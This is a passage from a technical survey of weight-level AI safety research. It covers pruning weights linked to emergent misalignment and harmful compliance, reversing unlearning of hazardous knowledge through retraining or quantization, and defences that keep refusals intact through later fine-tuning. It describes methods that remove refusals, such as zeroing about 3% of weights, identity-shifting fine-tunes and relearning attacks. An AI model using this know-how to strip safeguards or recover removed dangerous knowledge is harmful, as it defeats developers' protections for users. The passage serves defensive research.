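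When the deleted weights and the training data came from the same domain, misalignment fell substantially in all three models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters). In most cases it also fell when they came from different domains. Deleting random weights of similar magnitude had no such effect. In one example, Orgad and colleagues asked a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice how to make a quick buck. The unpruned version suggested selling counterfeit goods with false reviews and scored 7 out of 100 for alignment. The pruned version suggested reselling items bought cheaply online and scored 80.

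The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the training domain, about as strongly as the others. This is an advantage over Nadaf's experiment, where the narrow behaviour vanished along with the broad one. Orgad and colleagues measured the bad advice on the same prompts they had used to choose the weights, which they consider the hardest test. If those prompts were also in the fine-tuning data, memorised answers could account for some of the score, so fresh questions from the same domain would strengthen the evidence. General ability mostly survived, though Qwen 14B did significantly worse at coding after they removed the weights they had found using sports advice.

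A separate experiment targeted compliance with harmful requests by deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting weights found using one category of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in others, such as hate speech. The table shows the effect of deleting weights chosen using a general set of harmful requests. Harmfulness is a score from 0 to 1 under a jailbreak, and the other rows are percentages.

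| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68 | 64 | 69 | 65 |
| Accuracy on reasoning and language tests | 63 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Harmless financial questions refused | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
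| Harmless financial questions answered with an apology | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 |

Pruning lowered general benchmark scores only slightly, but the pruned Llama refused most harmless questions about money. Greater caution does not explain the whole effect, because pruning also reduced harmful answers when Orgad and colleagues removed the models' ability to refuse. In that test, harmfulness fell by 82% in Llama 8B and 95% in Qwen 14B, while accuracy on trivia questions dropped by at most five percentage points. Harmfulness fell by only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training.

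Running the same test on OLMo-3 7B extends Jain and colleagues' comparison of training methods to a real language model, since checkpoints are available from each stage of its training. With refusal removed, the reduction was 38.5% after supervised training, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after the final reinforcement learning. DPO therefore seems to make harmful behaviour easier to separate from other abilities than supervised training does. However, each stage builds on the previous one, so the amount of training changes along with the method.

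Compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment appear to depend on largely different weights. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights for harmful compliance before fine-tuning on bad advice, misalignment fell only occasionally, and by less than when they deleted the weights they had chosen for misalignment. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. The evidence for sharing concerns convergence within each behaviour and gives little support to a single set of "harm" weights behind both.

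### What else can make updates overlap

LoRA limits the rank of each update, but this limit alone does not make two updates overlap. It may still make models more likely to reuse existing directions, as Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on rank suggested. Repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning would control for this, and comparing the updates with a noise baseline such as Altaf's would show how concentrated they are.

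The effect of a shared starting model is harder to control for. On one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is gxᵀ, where x is the input to the matrix and g is the error signal at its output. Both depend on the starting model. Since a few directions account for much of the activation regardless of the text, two unrelated tasks can produce updates with similar input directions. Changing the random seed does not remove this overlap, because the pretrained weights stay the same. Harmless fine-tunes of the same model provide a baseline, since their updates also include whatever overlap the starting weights cause.

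Using separately pretrained models would remove the common starting point but make the matrices harder to compare, because the order of the hidden units inside an MLP is arbitrary. Two models can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and comparing their matrices directly would then show little similarity. Researchers would have to match the units first or compare the effects of the updates instead.

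The most direct control for format and style is a second fine-tune on the same questions, with good answers of similar length and tone. Fierro and Roger's subtraction method includes this control. A further check would be to compare fine-tunes on datasets that differ in format as well as subject, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt found little similarity between the activation directions for that pair.

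The pruning results have a different limitation, because a small set of weights does not have to be low-dimensional in the sense used for updates. The 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has only 1,000 nonzero entries out of a million, yet its stable rank is 1,000. Conversely, a matrix in which every entry is 1 has rank 1 and no zeros. Orgad and colleagues' result therefore does not show that emergent misalignment acts through a few directions. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could measure the stable rank of the matrix of deleted entries, or remove the leading singular vectors of a misaligned update and see whether the broad behaviour disappears while the narrow one remains.

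Overlap between sets of weights also needs its own baseline. Orgad and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. Two random sets that each contain 0.001% of the weights would have an index of about 0.000005, so almost any real overlap is far above chance. Their comparison with weights important for trivia questions is more useful. Those weights overlapped less with the misalignment sets than the misalignment sets did with one another. A low index does not guarantee independence. The sets for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content had indices below 0.033, but deleting one set sometimes impaired another ability.

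Two reference values would make the overlap between weight updates much easier to interpret. The overlap between runs on the same dataset with different seeds would give a realistic upper value, and the overlap between a misaligned run and a good-answer run on the same questions would give a lower value. If these values were 0.35 and 0.05, an overlap of 0.30 between medical and financial misalignment would be strong evidence of convergence. If the lower value were 0.28, nearly all of that overlap could come from the shared model and format.

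## Reversal tests on unlearned models

Comparing weight updates shows where fine-tuning changed a model, but not whether it removed anything. This matters most for unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to reveal it. If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, someone with a copy of the weights may be able to recover it. Researchers test for this by trying to reverse the unlearning.

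### How unlearning works

Unlearning methods start from a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains text the model should still handle normally.

Some methods train against the unwanted text. Gradient ascent lowers the log probability of each text in the forget set. Log probability has no lower limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after the text has become very unlikely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, the NPO loss is

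(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a constant. As r approaches 0, so does the loss, and the pressure on the weights fades.

Other methods keep the question and train the model on a substitute answer, such as random tokens, harmless text or a refusal.

A third approach redirects the model's activations. The best-known example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its loss on the forget set as

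L = Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, u is a random vector that stays fixed during training, and c sets its size.

This loss tends to produce a low-dimensional change because the target is the same for every token. The gradient with respect to h(t) is 2(h(t) − cu), and the −2cu part never varies, much like the shared opening token in Labunets's account of refusal. Suppose training brings the loss to zero. If m is the original average activation on the forget set and e(t) is each token's deviation from it, the change is

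cu − h(t) = (cu − m) − e(t).

The first part is one direction shared by all tokens. If it has length 20 and the deviations have a typical length of 5, it accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the squared change. The deviations also lie mostly in a few directions. The argument concerns activations at one layer, so the weight update that produces the change can still have a higher rank.

### Erased, suppressed or relearned

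A low score on the forget set can mean that the knowledge is gone (erased) or that the model no longer expresses it (suppressed). If the score rises after further training, the knowledge may have been there all along, or the training may have taught it from scratch. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to give the same further training to a control model that never saw the forget set.

Suppose the original model scores 60%, and both the unlearned model and the control score 30%. If further training raises the unlearned model to 55% but the control to only 33%, the unlearned model had kept the knowledge. If both reach 55%, the further training taught them the knowledge. If both stay near 33%, the result is consistent with erasure, although a different test might still recover the knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, could detect that a model had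 undergone unlearning from traces in its outputs and activations. A fully erased model should also lack these traces.

The right target for unlearning is therefore the control's score, which is often well above zero because a model can answer some questions correctly without having seen the answers.

### Image classifiers with a true control

Retraining a large language model without the forget set, to serve as a control, costs too much for most researchers. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues instead used small image classifiers, for which they could train the control from scratch. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Typical pictures would have left nothing to measure, because a classifier usually labels them correctly even if it has never seen them.

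The control labelled slightly under 50% of the 500 pictures correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy to about the same level, so by this measure they had succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further, using only the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% in the models unlearned by the weaker methods but hardly changed in the control.

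This is the clearest evidence in the field that unlearning can leave information in place, since the further training contained none of the forgotten examples and the control rules out ordinary generalisation. The recovery was somewhat weaker when new pictures replaced the retain set. But the experiment tested individual training examples in small networks, and a language model's knowledge of a subject may behave differently.

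Retrained classifiers also show a geometric sign of erasure. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained with and without a whole class of pictures. In the model trained without the class, activations for pictures of that class collapsed into fewer directions than activations for the other classes, whereas in the original model the two spectra looked similar. The difference was weaker when individual pictures were left out instead of a class. The paper's unlearning method inserts a trained projection into the original model without changing its weights, so it can only suppress what those weights encode.

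### Language models without one

For language models, researchers have to find substitutes for the control. One option is to use invented facts, as the TOFU benchmark does with its questions about fictitious authors. The model before training on those facts can then serve as the control. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* extends TOFU to five languages and finds that forgetting transfers unevenly between them, most strongly between languages with related scripts and families. If a model fails to give a fact in one language but still gives it in another, unlearning has not erased the fact.

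In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed another substitute, which splits the forget set into facts that give almost no information about one another. The tester makes the model unlearn all of them, retrains it on 80%, and tests it on the other 20%. Any recovery on that 20% must come mainly from information that unlearning left in the model. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

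Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about cybersecurity, biology and the dates of historical events. The table shows accuracy in percent. The combined method, explained below, steers unlearning away from the strongest directions.

| Subject | Original | After RMU | RMU, retrained | After combined method | Combined, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
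| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

After RMU, retraining restored about 90% of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity, 62% in biology and 88% for dates. RMU had evidently suppressed most of this knowledge rather than removing it.

One analysis of why unlearned knowledge returns so easily split the activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the few strongest components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. The weaker components changed less and recovered less. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern. In RMU, the random vector u cannot produce such a concentration because it has almost no component in any small set of directions, so the concentration would have to come from the part of the change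 that cancels the original activation.

A simplified model of training gives the recovered share of the change along component k as roughly

1 − exp(−a·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of training steps and a is a constant. By the time a strong component has recovered 90%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only 2.3%. The derivation assumes that the retraining data vary along the same strong directions as the forgotten text, and that the network responds linearly to small weight changes.

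The combined method applies this idea twice. It removes the strongest components from the activations before computing the loss, as Xiao and colleagues newly propose. It also removes the strongest components from the gradient, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang. The base loss pushes MLP outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. With that loss alone, accuracy on cybersecurity returned to 55.8% after retraining. It returned to 52.0% when only the activations were filtered, 37.2% when only the gradient was filtered, and 31.6% when both were. Filtering the activations thus helps mostly in combination with filtering the gradient.

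Removing 32 middle-ranked or 32 random directions from the activations, instead of the strongest ones, gave an accuracy of about 37% after retraining, so the choice of directions matters. Before retraining, though, these models had scored just under 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. If that gap is more than noise, the models were avoiding the correct answers, which requires some information about which answers are correct.

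### Collapse and recovery

A model's failure to recover unlearned knowledge does not on its own show erasure, because unlearning may have broken the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on Yi-6B and three of them on Qwen2.5-7B, with either one unlearning request or a series of up to 100. The table shows next-token accuracy for Yi-6B after 100 requests with gradient ascent. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

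| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Retain set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 14.4 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 6.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Xu and colleagues call the forgetting in the first two rows reversible and that in the last row irreversible. However, the model in the last row lost its ability to predict any text, which is not the goal of unlearning. They reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for permanent damage confined to the forget set, and none of these runs produced that.

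The recovered scores are also hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues retrained on the forget set itself. Two of the scores ended up above the original 78.9%, so the retraining must have taught the model some of the text. They suggest that unlearning and relearning together sharpen the model's representations, but direct practice on the test material is a simpler explanation. Without a comparison model that never saw the text, the table doesn't show how much of the improvement is recovery and how much is new learning.

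The activation measurements are more informative. In the reversible cases, the main direction of variation at each layer returned to roughly its original position whether retraining used the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. Unrelated text cannot have taught the model the forgotten passages, but the main direction reflects features common to most text, so its return doesn't show that the model has recovered any particular passage.

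Hu, Fu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), found that training on a small amount of loosely related public text could reverse unlearning. Some of the model's answers after this training could come from the new text or from inference, so a control matters more when the text is closer to the forgotten subject.

Probes can test for suppressed knowledge without retraining the model. *Suppression is not Deletion* examines four ways of making code models forget outdated library functions. Linear probes could still distinguish outdated from current usage in the unlearned models' activations, though the models may not use that information. The natural control is to run the same probe on a model that never saw the library, since the code itself may be enough to distinguish the two.

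### Small changes in the weights

Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, can accidentally undo unlearning. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that quantization can restore forgotten knowledge in language models. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such effect in their image classifiers, but further training did restore the forgotten information, so a model that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

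Siddiqui and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original generally resisted relearning better. Averaging the original model's weights with those of a vulnerable unlearned model gave a model that still worked well, but averaging them with the control's weights did not. They therefore tried adding random noise to every weight, or pushing the weights away from their starting point, while training on the retain set. Both methods made relearning much harder but somewhat reduced accuracy on new pictures. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a similar approach, repeatedly blending the weights with random ones.

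Distance alone does not prove erasure, however, since merely reordering an MLP's hidden units also moves its weights a long way.

### Unlearning a persona along one direction

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately used low-dimensional structure to try to make six models unable to adopt five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. The aim is to make each persona inaccessible, which is suppression in the terms used above, so an edited model may still be able to describe the persona.

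For each model and persona, they computed the difference in means between answers that showed the persona and answers to the same questions that showed a desirable opposite. They then trained the weights on the loss

max(0, s − s′ + m),

where s is the activation's component along that direction when a prompt asks for the persona, s′ is the original model's component when a prompt asks for the opposite, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once s is at least m below s′. A second term turns the rest of the activation towards its position under the opposite prompt.

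A judge model scored forgetting from 0 to 100, where 100 means no sign of the persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the forgetting score for sycophancy rose from 3.6 to 100, while average performance on general benchmarks fell from 68.7 to 65.8. In a test on Gemma 4 12B, the forgetting score was 18.3 with the first term alone, 14.9 with the second alone, and 59.2 with both, so the direction was not enough by itself.

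The edited Llama model could also still be prompted to express some of the personas. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite each request up to five times and scored the response that expressed the persona most strongly. The forgetting score then fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. Taking the worst of five attempts lowers any score somewhat, but the scores for the impolite, apathetic and evil personas were still 100.0, 99.0 and 91.5. Li and colleagues do not report testing whether further training restores the personas, a test that most unlearning methods fail.

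The comparison with standard methods shows how a high forgetting score can mislead. In an early test on the impolite persona, RMU scored 75.0, but the judge could assess only 3 of its 250 answers because the rest were too incoherent. With NPO, the model reproduced less of its earlier wording but stayed almost as rude.

### Protecting benign knowledge by projection

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses a subspace to limit the side effects of unlearning. Hacking and defending a network draw on much of the same knowledge, so removing one can damage the other. Ronchetti collected activations on benign technical questions, found the directions V that account for 95% of their squared size, and restricted the weight update to

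ΔW′ = ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

If a benign activation lies entirely within the protected subspace, ΔW′ has no effect on it.

One worry was that protecting benign knowledge would leave no room for unlearning. In the middle layers of four small models, the protected subspace left an average of 73.4% of dimensions free, but only 41.0% when Ronchetti protected 99% of the squared size. In the late attention layers he edited, 92.0% remained free at the 95% level.

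These percentages count dimensions and don't measure how much of the hazardous knowledge lies in them. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, the protected subspace is spanned by (1, 0), and a hazardous request produces the activation (3, 1). Half of the dimensions are free, but the free dimension contains only 10% of the activation's squared length. Hazardous and benign questions on the same subject produce similar activations, so most of what they have in common probably lies inside the protected subspace.

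Ronchetti's results fit that concern. After training against hacking texts with the restricted update, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, and still answered every benign one. But its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Only Granite 4.2 3B lost substantial accuracy on these questions, dropping from 38.4% to 28.1%, and its general-knowledge score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly makes models decline open-ended requests and does not erase the facts.

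It is therefore hard to conclude much from his relearning test. The restricted model did not recover over 100 training steps, whereas an unrestricted one regained half of its lost accuracy in 30. But the restricted model had lost only 1.2 percentage points, or about 23 of 1,987 questions.

### Does unlearning use the refusal direction?

None of these studies compares an unlearning change with the refusal direction in the same model, so there is no direct evidence that unlearning and refusal share directions. Whether they do probably depends on the unlearning method. RMU's target is random, and in a model with 4,096 dimensions its expected squared cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.00024. Training a model to refuse instead of giving the original answer is a form of refusal training and may well use the refusal direction.

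The training data in Ronchetti's experiment contained no refusals, but models that had refused some hazardous requests before the edit refused more often after it. SmolLM3-3B, which had complied with nearly all such requests, still did. This suggests, indirectly, that unlearned models may use a refusal mechanism they already had.

Unlearning could make a model refuse more often without any change along the refusal direction. Suppose a model gives a technical answer with probability 0.6, a refusal with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. If unlearning cuts the weight of the technical answer to a tenth and leaves the other two weights unchanged, the probability of refusal rises to 0.3/0.46, or about 65%. Jain and colleagues' unlearning and refusal updates have a similar form, but that does not show that the two share a direction.

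So far, the evidence supports only a resemblance between refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training and most unlearning leave the underlying knowledge in the model, and even harmless further training can weaken either. To show that they share a mechanism, researchers would need to measure the overlap between them in one model against a realistic baseline, and check whether ablating the refusal direction changes an unlearned model's knowledge scores more than the original model's.

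## Protecting safety behaviour during further training

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If safety behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace, a developer might be able to prevent this by blocking changes to that subspace and training the rest of the model as usual.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of such a region in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by |w × ∂L/∂w|, where L is the loss, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the instructions. Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the 7B model did not refuse from 0% to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared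 with 58% before the change. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix had a similar effect.

The 3% is only the part of the safety mechanism that Wei and colleagues could separate from general ability. When they removed the weights that scored highest on refusals, including those that ordinary instructions also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%.

### Freezing the safety weights

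The simplest defence is to freeze these weights during later training. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning on harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. With ten examples, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 23% with two thirds of the weights frozen. With 100 examples, the same freezing reduced the failure rate only from 94% to 89%.

Fine-tuning may create new pathways around the frozen weights. It can also change the activations that reach those weights, as may have happened with Nadaf's gradient filter.

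### Extending the safety update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen the safeguard before anyone else trains the model. If ΔW is the weight update from safety training and the columns of U are its top k output singular vectors, the new weights are

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · UUᵀΔW.

Perin and colleagues ran their main experiment on a Llama 2 7B model that they had aligned with 65,600 preference examples. They set k to 6 and α to 1.25, which made the part of the update along the six strongest directions 2.25 times as large. Jain and colleagues had earlier lengthened a whole safety update in their artificial world, but when Perin and colleagues did this, their model's output broke down sooner.

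The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after later fine-tuning. The last column gives results for a simpler defence that adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data. "Identity shifting" is a small dataset that gives the model a new, obedient character.

| Later training data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11 | 0 | 0 |
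| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Identity shifting | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX reduced usefulness only slightly. Accuracy on school mathematics was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without. Adding safety examples worked at least as well on four of the five datasets but, unlike LoX, requires control over the later training.

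LoX probably works by adding a margin. Suppose refusal requires a component of at least 3 along the safety directions, alignment supplies 5, and later training removes 4, leaving only 1. If LoX first raises the component to 11.25, the same training leaves 7.25 and the model still refuses. Longer or more forceful training could still use up the margin, and the results partly support this. At the highest learning rate tested on mathematics, LoX was no better than no defence, and at one checkpoint it was worse. But after six or fewer passes through Dolly at a raised learning rate, the most helpful LoX model complied with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for the most helpful undefended model.

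The method also needs a well-aligned model to start from. In a Llama 2 model aligned with only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the success rate of identity shifting attacks from 69.3% to 81.3%.

Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erodes the safety directions, because the share of the total update that lies along them falls. But the share can also fall just because the update grows in other directions. Suppose the aligned model's update has length 3 along the safety directions and 4 elsewhere, so its total length is 5 and the share is 0.60. If fine-tuning adds a change of length 12 that is outside the safety directions and perpendicular to the existing update, the total length becomes 13 and the share drops to 0.23, although the safety component is still 3. Models that kept a higher share did lose less safety, but measuring the safety component directly would give better evidence of erosion.

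### Keeping adapters away from harmful prompts

Other defences constrain the later training itself. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, a method with two parts. The first part sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices B and A. It runs harmful prompts through the model and collects the inputs X to each weight matrix W. It then uses the singular value decomposition of WXXᵀ to find the components of W that contribute least on those prompts. B and A start from these components, and the other components stay frozen.

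The other part is a projection P that removes every input direction the harmful prompts use, so that PX = 0. If W′ is the frozen part of the matrix, then whatever B and A learn,

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X.

If this holds exactly in every trained matrix, the first layer's output on those prompts cannot change, so the next layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the model. The first token of the answer depends only on the prompt, so the model starts a refusal as it did originally.

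In practice the guarantee is approximate. Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts to build the projection. At 20 tokens each, that would be 10,400 activations, enough to leave no direction in a 4,096-dimensional space completely unused, so the method presumably has to treat some rarely used directions as unused. New harmful prompts may also use directions that the sample did not.

The measured protection is nevertheless strong. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics with 10% unsafe examples mixed in. A classifier then flagged as harmful 56.0% of the model's answers to new malicious prompts after ordinary LoRA and 3.6% after GuardSpace, compared with 2.4% for the original model. GuardSpace also gave higher accuracy on the mathematics, at 28.0% compared with 23.8% for LoRA. Nearly all the protection came from the projection. The harmful rate was 52.0% without the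 projection, but only 5.2% without the special starting point. When the projection was built from 120 prompts, the rate was 24.8%, but it levelled off at 4% to 6% with more than about 220 prompts.

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, constrain only the starting point. They measure how a layer's outputs vary on the new task (C₊) and on refusals of harmful questions (C₋), and start the adapter in the directions with the largest eigenvalues of

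(1 − β)C₊ − βC₋.

Suppose the outputs on the task vary by 4 along one direction and by 3 along a second, while the outputs on the refusals vary by 6 and 1 along the same two directions. With β = 0, the adapter starts in the first direction, which matters more for the task. With β = 0.5, the two directions score −1 and 1, so the adapter starts in the second.

Luo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 25,600 mathematics examples, of which 1% were harmful. After full fine-tuning, a judge gave the worst possible rating to 23.9% of the model's answers to harmful questions. After SC-LoRA with β = 0.9, the figure was 1.2%, the same as before training. SC-LoRA also reached 45.3% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 41.5% for full fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA at a low learning rate preserved safety equally well but reached only 31.7% accuracy, so a defence can score well on safety simply because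 the model has learned less.

After harmless training on dialogue summaries, the model gave harmful answers to 18 of 330 questions (5.5%) with full fine-tuning, 8 (2.4%) with LoRA and none with SC-LoRA. Luo and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed. They warn that protection may fade over longer training, since nothing keeps the adapter in its starting subspace. When they used SC-LoRA to protect factual knowledge instead of safety, accuracy on one set of questions still fell from 18.9% to 10.6%.

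### Low-rank refusal training

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, start from the opposite problem, that safety training can damage other abilities. They trained three models on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.05%, but accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. With rank-8 LoRA, the jailbreaks succeeded 0.45% of the time and MMLU accuracy was 53.5%. LoRA reduced MMLU accuracy more in Mistral 7B, from 56.8% to 53.4%.

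Their explanation is that the LoRA update is nearly orthogonal to the original weights. They compared the top eight input singular vectors of the update with the top eight of the original matrix. The largest dot product was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

Much of this orthogonality may come from LoRA's random initialization, because the input directions of BA lie in the span of the rows of A, which start out random. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 dot products between random unit vectors would be about 0.04, so a value below 0.1 is close to chance. Random initialization cannot fully explain the result, because the LoRA updates for finance and code had higher similarities than the one for safety. An update orthogonal to eight directions could also still interfere with other abilities along thousands of others.

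*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) imposes a stricter condition. It projects safety gradients so that the weight update ΔW doesn't change the layer's outputs for K, a matrix of activations from general tasks (ΔW·K = 0). This is the reverse of GuardSpace's approach.

Neither kind of orthogonality shows that the added safety will last, because a safety update can be orthogonal to the original weights and still lie along the direction in which the next update changes them. Mou and colleagues trained in three rounds, adding new types of jailbreak each time, and jailbreak success in Llama fell to 1.5%. But all three rounds were safety training, so none of them pushed the model to become less safe.

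### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind many of these defences in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the main output directions of each model's alignment update, fine-tuned the aligned model on useful or harmful data, and kept only the part of the new update along those directions. They repeated the analysis with updates from training on safe answers alone.

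Useful and harmful updates had about the same share of their squared norm in the alignment directions, and that share was no larger than in random subspaces of equal dimension. But the alignment directions had more influence on behaviour. Keeping the part of an update that lay in these directions preserved more mathematics skill after useful training, and more harmfulness after harmful training, than keeping the part in random directions.

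Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on mathematics data, 20% of which was harmful. The table shows mathematics accuracy (in percent) and harmfulness (on a scale from 1 to 5) when they kept half of the directions.

| Model and measure | Before training | Strongest half kept | Random half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | 47 | 55 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
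| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 61 | 65 | 64 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | 74 | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the strongest directions account for more of both the accuracy and the harmfulness, as Ponkshe and colleagues argue. The 7B model fits this claim less well, because its strongest half preserved more harmfulness than the random half but no more accuracy. The differences are small. When the researchers instead removed the strongest directions, accuracy fell faster than when they removed random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

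They also compared the updates with one another. They reasoned that if a safety subspace existed, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update it undoes. Instead, the highest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. This is weaker evidence, because both updates started from the same aligned model, which produces overlap by itself.

In the activation test, harmful and mathematical prompts produced activations with overlapping main directions, and two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematical prompts. This test has a different weakness because main directions describe how activations vary within a set of prompts and can miss what separates two sets. For example, if harmful prompts give activations of (±10, 1) and harmless ones give (±10, −1), both sets have the same main direction, but the second coordinate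 separates them perfectly. The refusal direction is computed from the difference between the two sets' means, so it could exist in all five models without showing up in this test.

### Do the results conflict?

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits. Their evidence is strong against one type of defence, which filters a finished update by its output directions. LoX and GuardSpace work differently, and neither needs a subspace specific to safety.

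LoX amplifies the changes made by alignment training along their strongest directions. Even if those directions also affect the model's usefulness, amplifying them can still make refusals harder to remove. The finding that these directions are especially influential may help explain why six directions are enough.

GuardSpace separates prompts by the inputs they give a matrix. Suppose a harmful prompt gives the input (1, 0) and a mathematics question gives (0, 1). An update that adds a vector u in proportion to the second coordinate affects the mathematics question but not the harmful prompt. If u were the direction that refusal training writes to, Ponkshe and colleagues' projection would show complete overlap, even though the update would not change refusal. GuardSpace also applies its constraint during training, so the model can still learn the task another way, whereas projecting a finished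 update only removes what the model has already learned.

This separation is easy in the published tests, which trained on mathematics, film reviews, news topics and dialogue summaries. Questions from a chemist or a network administrator are much more similar to harmful requests. If their inputs use the same directions, GuardSpace must either block some of the useful learning or leave refusal unprotected, and the trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues describe would return. Nadaf's persona projection had a severe form of this problem, removing the narrow behaviour along with the broad one. A further test would build the projection from harmless prompts. If refusal survived equally well, GuardSpace would be preserving the model's general processing of text rather than anything specific to safety.

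These defences also choose their directions before training starts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a 2026 study of guard models that classify requests as harmful or harmless, computes a safety subspace once and holds it fixed. The curvature argument of Springer and colleagues suggests that protection based on fixed directions could fail in long training runs. With GuardSpace, however, the share of harmful answers stayed near its lowest level through eight passes over the data, whereas without the projection it exceeded 20% after six or seven.

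### When behaviour returns but the edit remains

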